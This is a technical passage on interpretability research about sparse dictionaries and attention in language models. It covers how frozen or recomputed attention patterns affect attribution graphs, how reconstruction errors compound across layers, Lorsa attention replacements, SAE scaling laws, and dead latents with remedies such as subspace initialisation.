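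$$s^h_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q^h d_i)\cdot(W_K^h d_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where each direction first goes through the layer's normalisation. They then apply a softmax for each query latent across the whole dictionary, as if every latent were a separate token competing for attention. A latent counts as a query specialist if its ten highest weights add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. On average across layers, 54% of the latents in Gemma 2 9B met this standard and about 10% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Deng attribute part of the gap to the Llama dictionary, which has 32,768 latents against 16,384 and so more competitors in the simulated softmax.

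The predictions were tested by deleting latents in the running model. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern of the predicted head by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison latent of similar length, at the same position in the same text, changed it by at most 0.0017. The specialists had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of pairs. Key hubs, latents that attract attention from many queries, also had larger effects than their comparison latents, but they changed average attention from later tokens by only around 0.001. Each test used the text on which the latent fires most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller.

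Luger and colleagues used the weights similarly to study an answer-selecting head. The "correct answer" feature and several other features that mark relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Multiple choice therefore appears to be one case of a broader behaviour, in which the head finds the content the model is about to repeat. None of the head's strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions.

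You can't tell from the weights how strongly latents fire. In a made-up example, a pair of latents that scores 0.5 contributes 40 to the attention score when its activations are 10 and 8, while a pair that scores 2 contributes 2 when both activations are 1. The project on bilinear dictionaries raised this objection to reading its own matrix $M$ directly, and also noted that a high score doesn't matter if the two latents never occur in the same text. Its mask is trained on text, which addresses both problems.

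Liu and Deng's simulated competition also replaces the tokens in a real text with every latent in the dictionary. It leaves out the SAE's bias, its error term and the rotation these models apply to encode distance. Liu and Deng normalise each latent separately, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. They found that this mostly preserves the ranking of latents, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 or higher in Gemma 2 9B.

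Feature splitting also lowers the scores. If an SAE represents one feature with two latents that each supply half of it, each latent gets half the score and may fall below the threshold, even though the head responds to their sum as before. The scores also cover only the layer directly after the SAE, so they miss latents whose information travels through the residual stream to a head beyond that layer.

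## How errors grow when attention patterns are frozen or approximated

A missing latent or a shifted score first causes an error in a single head. Researchers usually want to follow information through many heads and layers, where these errors combine. How fast the errors grow depends on whether researchers freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values or recompute them from the reconstructions.

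### One head with a frozen pattern

Suppose a researcher replaces the residual stream at every source token with its SAE reconstruction and holds one head's pattern at its original values. Write $\varepsilon_s$ for the error term at source token $s$. The weights are now constants, so the head is a linear map. Leaving out normalisation, the error in its output at position $t$ is

$$\Delta o_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_OW_V\,\varepsilon_s .$$

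The value matrix $W_V$ removes much of the error before it reaches the output. A head in GPT-2 Small reads a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so on average only a twelfth of a randomly directed error's squared length lies in that subspace.

Averaging over tokens removes more. If the errors that get through $W_OW_V$ are independent between tokens, average to zero and have an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$, then

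$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta o_t\rVert^2=\sigma^2\sum_s A_{t,s}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}=1/\sum_s A_{t,s}^2$ is the effective number of attended tokens. A head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens therefore has an error of typical length $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is a tenth of $\sigma$ for 100 tokens. A copying head gets little of this benefit. In the invented pattern for the second "Aunt", $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.5, and the error on "Sally" arrives almost intact.

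Errors that point the same way on every token don't shrink at all. If each one is a shared vector $c$ plus an independent part, the shared vector passes through unchanged because the weights sum to one:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta o_t\rVert^2=\lVert c\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the squared length of the independent part only. Even a small shared part matters. If it accounts for a tenth of the squared error on each token, the output error after an even average over 100 tokens is 33% as long as the error on one token, compared with 10% if there were no shared part. Shared errors arise easily. A dictionary with no latent for the subject of a document produces a similar error on every token about that subject, and in Qwen models the trace of a text's first word can produce the same error throughout the text.

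The head also averages the signal, so the relative error falls only for information the attended tokens share, such as a topic, and only if their errors have no shared part.

### Why attribution graphs hold patterns fixed

*Circuit Tracing* freezes attention patterns because of this linearity. The method replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, it then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model.

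Between one latent and the next, information can then take only two kinds of step. It stays in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or a head moves it, which multiplies it by a constant matrix. For a source latent with activation $f_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target latent with encoder direction $w_t$, the graph's edge is

$$f_s\sum_{p}\,w_t^{\top}\Bigl(\prod_{i\in p}\pi_i\Bigr)d_s,\qquad \pi_i=I\ \ \text{or}\ \ A^{h}\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h},$$

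with one term for every path $p$ between the two. (A cross-layer latent adds up such terms for each layer it writes to.) The target's activation before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

In an invented example, a "Sally" latent on the first "Sally" has an activation of 3. A copying head attends to that token with a weight of 0.81, and its OV matrix maps the latent's direction to a vector whose dot product with the encoder of a "say Sally" latent is 0.5. The edge between the two latents is then $3\times0.81\times0.5\approx1.2$. Halving the "Sally" latent's activation would halve the edge.

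Without freezing, the effect of one latent would depend on the values of many others, because the 0.81 comes from multiplying query activations by key activations and then applying a softmax that depends on every other token. Dividing the credit between latents would then require some convention.

Researchers have since applied the same procedure to open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use it on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and describe the computed effects as exact, given the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extend it to Gemma 3 4B with images as well as text, where each image takes up 256 tokens. The frozen patterns fix how much the language model draws on each of these tokens, and the graph does not explain those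 amounts.

### Effects that have no edge

Suppose a researcher weakens the features on the second "Aunt" that direct the copying head to "Sally", and the head's weight on "Sally" falls from 0.81 to 0.2. In the running model, the contribution to "say Sally" drops from 1.2 to 0.3. The frozen graph predicts no change along this path, because the "Aunt" features influence it only through the weight, which the graph holds constant.

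In *Circuit Tracing*, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contributing a letter, but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that "National" matters mainly by shaping where heads attend, which the graph would not show.

Kamath and colleagues confirmed a similar gap when they prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). The earlier graph correctly had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it did not explain why small turned into large. A limited set of heads carried those edges, and features for the idea of an opposite contributed to their queries. When the researchers suppressed these query features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict synonyms of "petit".

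Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models finish rhyming couplets, such as one whose first line ends in "stayed" and whose second ends in "laid". Partway through the second line, features for approaching the end of a line of poetry become active. They cause heads to attend back to the end of the first line, and those heads bring forward features for the rhyming sound. A frozen graph can contain the edges that carry the sound features forward, but not the influence of the end-of-line features on where the heads attend. That influence is part of the paper's main finding, and Hanna and Ameisen support it with separate evidence.

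Interventions may not expose these gaps, because researchers often freeze attention patterns there too. To check its graphs, *Circuit Tracing* changes a feature while holding attention patterns at their original values. It acknowledges that a direct edge is then nearly certain to pass the test, since the graph and the experiment use the same linear weights. The experiment is more informative about whether effects further downstream match the graph's predictions, but it still excludes any effect that travels through a changed attention pattern.

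### One head with a recomputed pattern

If the head computes its pattern from the reconstructions, the errors also enter the scores. Write $\delta q=W_Q\,\varepsilon_t$ for the error in the query and $\delta k_s=W_K\,\varepsilon_s$ for the error in the key at token $s$. The recomputed score differs from the original by

$$\Delta_s=\frac{-\,\delta q\cdot k_s\;-\;q\cdot\delta k_s\;+\;\delta q\cdot\delta k_s}{\sqrt d}.$$

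The query error meets every original key, the original query meets every key error, and the two errors meet each other. The last product is usually small when both errors are small. Passing the new scores through the softmax gives

$$\hat A_{t,s}=\frac{A_{t,s}\,e^{\Delta_s}}{\sum_r A_{t,r}\,e^{\Delta_r}},$$

so each weight is multiplied by $e^{\Delta_s}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

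The effect of an error in an attention score depends on how far apart the scores are. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.88, and an error of −1 in its score cuts this to 0.73. With scores of 8 and 0, the same error leaves the weight above 0.999, while with equal scores it cuts the weight from 0.50 to 0.27.

With a frozen pattern, an error shared by all source tokens reaches the output in full, while independent errors largely average out if attention is spread widely. When the pattern isn't frozen, the errors have the opposite effect on it, because a shared error shifts every score equally and leaves the pattern unchanged, while independent errors distort it.

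In a long text, noise in the attention scores also tends to pull a focused head towards an even average. Suppose a head puts 0.81 of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others, whose scores acquire independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Some of their weights rise and others fall, but the exponential makes the rises larger, so their combined weight before rescaling grows by a factor of about $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$. After rescaling, the weight on the one token falls to about 0.72, even though its own score is exact. With a standard deviation of 2, it falls to about 0.37.

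The total error in the output has a part for the changed weights and a part for the reconstructed values:

$$\Delta o_t=\sum_s\bigl(A_{t,s}-\hat A_{t,s}\bigr)W_OW_V\,x_s+\sum_s\hat A_{t,s}\,W_OW_V\,\varepsilon_s .$$

In the two-token example, 0.15 of the weight moves to the wrong token, and the first sum equals 0.15 times the difference between what the head would copy from the two tokens. This error is zero if both tokens carry the same information, but it can be serious if one is "Sally" and the other is "Mary".

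A reconstruction can lose such a choice entirely. In the previous section's invented scores, the preference for "Sally" came only from the error terms. Without them, both names score 3.5, and the head attends to them equally. A frozen pattern would keep the original preference for "Sally", so a test with frozen patterns would not show that the reconstructions no longer contain the reason for it.

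Freezing patterns doesn't always make a model look better, however, because it also prevents other heads from compensating for damage, as they apparently did when Kamath and colleagues suppressed copying in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A run that recomputes the patterns includes both the errors in the scores and any such compensation.

### Several layers replaced at once

When substitutes replace several layers in one run, each layer receives the mistakes of the ones before it. Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the original residual stream and the replacement model's at layer $\ell$. The original layer adds $F_\ell$ and the substitute adds $\hat F_\ell$. For small errors,

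$$e_{\ell+1}\approx(I+J_\ell)\,e_\ell+\eta_\ell,\qquad \eta_\ell=F_\ell(\hat x_\ell)-\hat F_\ell(\hat x_\ell).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how much the original layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. The existing error passes through the layer, and the substitute adds its own error $\eta_\ell$ on the input it receives in the replacement model. In an attention layer with frozen patterns, $J_\ell$ includes only the OV computation. If the patterns are recomputed, it also includes the effect of errors on the attention scores.

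Suppose each of 18 layers adds an error of length 1, and passing through a layer multiplies the length of any older error by a fixed factor. The final error depends on that factor and on whether the new errors line up:

| Factor per layer | Errors at right angles | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 1.1 | 11.9 | 45.6 |

Raising the factor from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the final error about five times as large, even though each substitute is as accurate as before. Measuring each layer's reconstruction error separately is therefore not enough to predict how well the whole replacement model will work.

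The errors $\eta_\ell$ can also be larger than such measurements suggest. Researchers train each dictionary on the original model's activations, but in a full replacement run it receives activations that earlier substitutes have distorted. These may be unlike anything in its training data.

*Circuit Tracing* shows the combined effect for MLP layers. Its largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents, uses 88 per token on average and leaves a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When the dictionary replaced all the MLP layers and the attention layers recomputed their patterns, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To make the test fairly hard, the paper used only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

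The frozen version used for graphs matches the original on every prompt by construction, because the researchers both freeze the attention patterns and add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant. The gap between 50% and a perfect match therefore can't be attributed to attention. A run with frozen patterns and no added error terms would separate the error caused by the MLP substitutes from the error caused by letting the patterns change in response.

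Matching outputs on an unchanged prompt is also a weak test of whether two models work the same way. So the researchers changed an activation in both the original and the frozen replacement, and compared how the change spread through later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the changes drifted gradually, but their size could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the frozen replacement holds the normalisation factors constant. Both models had frozen attention patterns in this test, so errors in attention scores did not cause the growth.

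A substitute can reproduce a layer's output and still respond wrongly when its input changes, because that response depends on its slopes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the slopes of transcoders with those of the MLP layers they imitate in Gemma 3 4B. The match came mainly from latents that copy a single neuron of the original layer, and the other latents' slopes agreed much less. Across the late layers, keeping only the original layer's most active neurons matched its slopes at least as well as the transcoders did. In the recursion, the replacement model can therefore pass earlier errors on differently from the original model, even where $\eta_\ell$ is small. Attention substitutes have the same problem with more slopes to match, since recomputed patterns respond to every token.

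### When error nodes take over

Anthropic's researchers ran into this accumulation of errors when they tried to add attention to their graphs. Their first difficulty was the number of paths. At each layer between two transcoder latents, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any head. In a model with 12 heads per layer, five layers allow $13^5=371{,}293$ combinations, even without counting the intermediate tokens. The frozen graph gives the correct total over all these paths but doesn't show which heads were responsible.

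Kamath and colleagues wanted latents at every layer so that each edge would cross at most one layer of heads. They tried training SAEs on the output of each attention layer and using them alongside the transcoders. They also tried replacing attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose latents move information from one token to another through linear combinations of the layer's heads. With both methods, error built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they settled on SAEs trained on the residual stream.

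A simple sum makes the result plausible. The residual stream at a late layer is the token embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far. If a graph describes each of these outputs with its own dictionary, the errors add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\sum_{\ell}\bigl(\varepsilon_\ell^{\text{attn}}+\varepsilon_\ell^{\text{MLP}}\bigr).$$

Two errors per layer make 36 errors after 18 layers. If each has a length of 1, their sum has a length of 6 when they are all at right angles to each other and 36 when they all point the same way. The errors add up even if every dictionary reads the original model's activations and no layer receives distorted input. An SAE on the residual stream at layer 18 reconstructs the whole sum, so it has only one error.

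That single error can still be large, as splicing showed for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Kamath and colleagues found that the accumulated errors were worse overall in their models. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they could add up the errors in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because Gemma Scope includes SAEs for all three sites at every layer of those models.

Residual-stream SAEs also lose information along a traced path. If a tenth of each latent's input comes from error nodes at every layer, a trace back through ten layers can assign only about 35% of the influence to latents, since $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. On unusual text, error nodes can block a trace almost completely. *Circuit Tracing* describes a request for malware, written in scrambled capital letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have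 no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

In return, residual-stream SAEs make the role of each head easy to read. An edge between latents at neighbouring layers splits into a part through the residual connection, a part through the MLP layer and a part through attention. The attention part is

$$\sum_h f_s\,f_t\,\bigl(d_t^{\top}W_O^hW_V^h\,d_s\bigr)\,A^h_{t,s},$$

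so each head's share is one term of the sum. Kamath and colleagues call these shares head loadings, and use them to choose which heads' scores to explain.

The drawback is at the MLP layers. Transcoders replace an MLP layer with latents whose effects add up, but an edge between residual-stream latents has to pass through the original layer, which is nonlinear. The researchers approximate that layer by its slope at the current input. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\,a+b-1.5)$, with $a=b=1$. Its output is 0.5 and its slope with respect to $a$ is 1, so the attribution credits $a$ with an effect of 1. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by only 0.5, because the neuron then switches off. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the particular prompt.

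The choice therefore replaces accumulated reconstruction errors with approximate edges. ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, uses no substitute layers and so can't accumulate their errors, but someone still has to interpret each of its low-dimensional signals.

### Replacing the attention layer

An attention-output SAE doesn't replace attention. The original heads have to run first, and the SAE then rewrites what they produced. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), from He and colleagues, does the whole job of the layer with thousands of small heads. Each Lorsa head $h$ computes an attention pattern, reads one number from each source token and adds up the results:

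$$z^h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,\bigl(w_v^h\cdot x_s\bigr),\qquad \hat o_t=\sum_{h\in\text{Top}_K(t)}z^h_t\,w_o^h .$$

Each head $h$ reads from a single direction, $w_v^h$, and writes to a single direction, $w_o^h$. At each token, the layer keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest $z^h_t$.

A standard head writes many directions, and several heads often jointly write one. Each Lorsa head writes only one direction, so it corresponds to an SAE latent, and $z^h_t$ corresponds to the latent's activation. He et al. trained Lorsa heads on every layer of two models, with each group of heads sharing one set of query and key weights.

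| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each query and key | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25M and 18M | 64M and 512M |

Sharing query and key weights reduces the number of parameters, but the researchers would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys as well. Performance fell when they reduced the query and key dimensions, especially below those of the original heads. Computing where to attend thus seems to take more dimensions than computing what to copy.

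Lorsa is trained to reproduce the original layer's output, with squared error as the loss. An SAE has the same target but also receives it as input, whereas Lorsa has to compute the output from the residual stream at all earlier tokens. Equal reconstruction error would therefore be a stronger result for Lorsa than for an SAE. He and colleagues also compared how well a language model could explain Lorsa and SAE units in Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

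A Lorsa head's activation is also easier to explain than an SAE latent's. The terms $A^h_{t,s}\,(w_v^h\cdot x_s)$ show which source tokens produced $z^h_t$, and there is only one attention pattern to explain, whereas explaining an SAE latent requires combining the frozen patterns of all the original heads. On "36+62=", three heads in Llama-3.1-8B's Lorsa layers carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and the third to final digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 activates all three.

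Lorsa's attention patterns need not match those of the original heads. It has eight times as many patterns as the layer it replaces, and about a quarter of its heads correspond to work spread over several original heads. In Pythia-160M, a Lorsa head that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, both of which complete repeated sequences. He et al. found that Lorsa does more than copy the original patterns, which they take as a sign that it separates functions mixed together in the original heads.

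The training objective doesn't guarantee this reading. It compares only outputs, and in a long text many different patterns can give the same output. For example, a Lorsa head could produce the right vector by attending to a neighbouring token with similar content. This ambiguity is a smaller problem for Lorsa than for a single observed output, because the same weights have to produce good outputs on hundreds of millions of tokens, and a wrong pattern that works in one text will usually fail in another. Adding a loss on the patterns, as the bilinear dictionaries for GPT-2 Small do, would constrain Lorsa further, but that loss requires matching pairs of heads, and 96 patterns have no natural pairing with 12.

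Using Lorsa for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLP layers, one could replace every nonlinear layer of a model with sparse units. The recursion above would then apply twice per layer. Errors from earlier layers would disturb the Lorsa scores and could change which heads are in the top $K$, so a small error could replace one head's entire contribution with another's.

A test would have to measure fidelity twice, once with the patterns recomputed and once with them frozen. The frozen run would use the patterns Lorsa computes from the original model's activations, along with the list of heads active at each token. It can't use the original heads' patterns, because Lorsa has no heads that correspond to them. If the replacement matched the original model much better in the frozen run, most of the lost fidelity would come from errors in where the heads attend. If it matched no better,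 errors in the transcoders and in what Lorsa copies would be the more likely cause, and improving the attention scores would help little.

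## Whether larger dictionaries close the gaps

Many of these errors occur because the dictionary lacks a latent, so the obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. OpenAI has trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, and Wang and colleagues have trained SAEs with up to a million latents on attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. That is about 40 times as many latents as in most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Kissane and colleagues used.

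### A power law with a floor

The usual description of how SAE error depends on size comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and fitted the normalised error as

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k),$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active per token. The fit gave $A(k)=e^{-0.50}k^{0.26}$, $\alpha(k)=0.017+0.042\ln k$ and $B(k)=e^{-1.32}k^{-0.085}$. The first term is a power law that shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term, the floor, doesn't depend on $n$ at all.

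With 50 active latents, the exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.18 and the floor is about 0.19. The formula then gives an error of 0.48 for 16,384 latents, 0.33 for a million and 0.27 for 16 million. A dictionary a thousand times larger therefore removes a little over 40% of the error. Halving the part above the floor takes about 46 times as many latents. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

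The remaining error still degrades the model's predictions. Splicing the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the residual stream. But the resulting loss was what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The researchers had not expected a floor, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any vector. With enough latents to cover every direction, one active latent per token would be sufficient, although such a dictionary would have no structure worth studying. The floor therefore describes what training achieves at the sizes they tried. They hypothesize that activations mix more and less structured components. On pure random noise with 768 dimensions, the exponent was only 0.04, against about 0.26 on GPT-2 Small activations. Increasing a dictionary 64-fold would cut the error by about 66% with an exponent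 of 0.26, but only 15% with 0.04. Over the range of sizes people train, error that shrinks this slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose that reconstruction improves slowly as dictionaries grow because some features vary along a curve or a surface instead of a single direction. Suppose activations lie evenly on a circle and one latent is active at a time. Ten evenly spaced latents leave an average error of about 3%, and twenty leave about 0.8%, because halving the spacing quarters the error. On a ten-dimensional surface, halving the spacing would take about a thousand times as many latents.

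They tested the idea on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Measures of the activations' curvature predicted how fast the error fell as the SAEs got larger, even for blocks of layers left out of the fit. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor on the error. At the six layers with enough sizes, the floor was higher where the activations were more curved and had more dimensions. They also built 150 artificial surfaces, on which the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest size. Google trained its SAEs of different sizes on different amounts of data, so the Gemma results mix the effects of size and training.

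No one appears to have fitted this law to attention outputs. OpenAI's researchers trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, but used them to compare learning rates and errors between sites. The closest available evidence comes from the SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained. Understanding their results requires a closer look at effective rank.

### How many dimensions attention outputs use

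To compute an effective rank, Wang and colleagues collect 10 million activation vectors, subtract their mean and find the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of the resulting matrix. Each singular value is proportional to the activations' standard deviation along one direction. With shares $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

If four directions have singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the effective rank is $2^{1.75}\approx3.4$. Four equal singular values would give 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1. This measure gives weak directions more weight than variance does. The first direction here holds 73% of the variance, because variance depends on the squares of the singular values.

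The attention output of the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B has an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096 dimensions, or 61%, compared with 88% for the residual stream there. The remaining dimensions are weak but not empty. About 75% of the attention output's singular values exceed a hundredth of the largest one, compared with all of them at the other two sites. The model depends little on this long tail of weak directions, which is why the strongest 39.1% of dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of the loss.

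The gap between attention and MLP outputs is consistent across models, but the gap between attention outputs and the residual stream is not. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, on computer code, the attention output had a higher effective rank than the residual stream (2,410 against 2,000). The same was true of Qwen3-4B on general text (1,122 against 990). One possible reason is the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in the residual streams of other Qwen models, since one very large singular value reduces the shares of all the others and so lowers the effective rank.

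The low rank comes largely from the output matrix $W_O$. The variance of the output $o=W_Oz$ along a unit direction $e$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(e\cdot o)=\lVert v\rVert^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat v\cdot z),\qquad v=W_O^\top e,\quad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

so a direction can be weak because the heads vary little along it or because $W_O$ shrinks it. For the strongest directions, the output's variance follows that of $z$. The steep drop among the weakest directions comes mainly from $W_O$.

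In the abstract of the ICML version of their paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank of attention outputs to overlap between heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer that each write 128 numbers, for a total of 4,096, which is also the width of the residual stream. The heads could therefore fill the whole space only if no two of them wrote in the same directions. For example, if two heads each write two dimensions into a four-dimensional space and share one direction, their output has only three dimensions, even though $z$ has four.

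### Latents that never fire

A dictionary can use far fewer latents than its nominal size. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. Dead latents are common at every site unless researchers take measures against them. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of latents died without such measures, and an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones.

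Attention outputs are affected more than the other sites. The Llama Scope SAEs each have 32,768 latents, with 50 active per token. They had many dead latents at every attention layer and at the last two MLP layers, which also have a low effective rank. Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B in several sizes. The table gives their results with 64 active latents per token, and the last column is calculated from the percentages.

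| Activation | Effective rank | Dead, of 16,384 latents | Dead, of 65,536 latents | Live, of 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 67% | 83% | about 11,200 |
| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 42% | 67% | about 21,300 |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 42% | 67% | about 21,600 |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 0.02% | 0.15% | about 65,400 |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 2% | 19% | about 53,200 |
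| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.15% | 0.08% | about 65,500 |

At the attention sites, a dictionary four times as large had only a little over twice as many live latents. Low rank can't be the only cause of dead latents, though. With 32 active latents per token, 61% of the latents in the largest SAE for the layer 15 residual stream were dead, even though the effective rank there is as high as at the other residual-stream sites.

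Random initialisation is a plausible cause of dead latents. Before training, each latent points in a random direction, so its length is spread over all 4,096 dimensions, including the weak ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the variation lies in 768 dimensions. A random latent has less than a fifth of its squared length there, while a latent that lies entirely inside responds about 2.3 times as strongly. During training, some latents turn towards the strong directions first and take most of the places in the top $k$. The others never enter the top $k$, so they receive no gradient and cannot turn. Wang and colleagues show a strong correlation between low rank and dead latents, and they describe a mismatch of this kind between random latents and the activations. They say that the causal mechanism is unresolved, and leave open whether the mismatch works through the dynamics of training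 or through competition between latents.

### What the repair gains

Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts every latent inside the strong directions. They find the 768 strongest directions of the activations and collect them as the columns of a matrix $V$. They then project each random decoder direction onto that space,

$$W_D\leftarrow W_D\,VV^\top,$$

and use the transpose of the result as the encoder. Training can still move latents out of the subspace afterwards. Any number of directions from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably, but projecting onto a random subspace made the results worse than ordinary initialisation. The benefit therefore depends on choosing the directions that the activations use.

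The main alternative is an auxiliary loss, which OpenAI also used. It gives dead latents a gradient by training them to reconstruct what the live ones missed. The next table compares the methods on the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents. The errors are normalised mean squared errors.

| Active latents per token | Dead, standard TopK | Dead, subspace initialisation | Error, standard TopK | Error, auxiliary loss | Error, subspace initialisation |
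|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20,395 | 11 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,144 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| 60 | 12,239 | 3 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| 70 | 8,855 | 2 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

With 50 active latents, the new initialisation added about 16,000 live latents, almost doubling the working dictionary, but reduced the error by only 5%. Allowing the standard SAE ten more active latents per token, with no other change, reduced the error by 7%. The loss from splicing fell from 0.0084 to 0.0078 nats. The 5% reduction is not surprising, because OpenAI's formula, fitted to a different model and site, gives a 7% reduction for doubling a dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents. At other layers of Llama-3.1-8B and at two layers of Qwen3-8B, the reductions ranged from 5% to 12%.

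The number of dead latents is a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. At layer 7, the auxiliary loss left 98 dead latents and an error of 0.298, while subspace initialisation left 5,308 dead latents but had a lower error of 0.289. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their largest SAEs, where the auxiliary loss kept more latents alive but gave worse reconstructions, and the latents it revived contributed little.

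Wang and colleagues then scaled the attention SAE for layer 15 from 16,000 to a million latents. Subspace initialisation gave a lower error than either standard TopK training or the auxiliary loss at every size. It still left many dead latents at the largest sizes, so they also replaced the usual training algorithm, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for every weight. If a latent hasn't fired for a while, its average is out of date and can cause an oversized update when the latent fires again, which may stop it from ever firing again. SparseAdam updates only the weights and averages of latents with a gradient. With both changes, the share of dead latents in the million-latent SAE fell from 87% to below 1%, and the error at large sizes was the lowest of all the methods.

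This is the best evidence that larger dictionaries keep improving attention reconstructions, but it doesn't establish whether the loss approaches a floor. The study compares methods at each size and reports no fitted exponent or floor. It also used 800 million training tokens for every size. OpenAI found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, so an SAE 64 times as large would need about 15 times as many. Wang and colleagues describe their results as losses at convergence, but if attention outputs behave like GPT-4's residual stream, the largest SAE was further from convergence than the smallest. The diversity of the data also matters, and *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the joint effect of dictionary size and activation diversity by adapting a law from language models in which repeated data help less and less.

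The initialisation helped little when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced their number, as in Llama Scope. In JumpReLU SAEs trained this way, latents drifted out of the strong directions during the early phase. The gains were also minimal at the residual stream of layer 15.

Starting latents in the strong directions could make an SAE miss the weak ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well live latents line up with the weakest directions, which they call the dead subspace. No live latent in either the standard SAE or the new one had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with this subspace, and the squared error inside it was nearly the same, at 0.00350 and 0.00334. They suggest that features there may be too small for an SAE to learn, or that the subspace contains only small parts of features that lie mostly elsewhere.

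A low-variance direction can still matter. For example, a direction that served only a rare surname would be among the weakest, and the loss figures can't rule out such cases because they are averages. A simple check would be to keep only the strongest 39.1% of dimensions and measure the loss separately on rare copied tokens.

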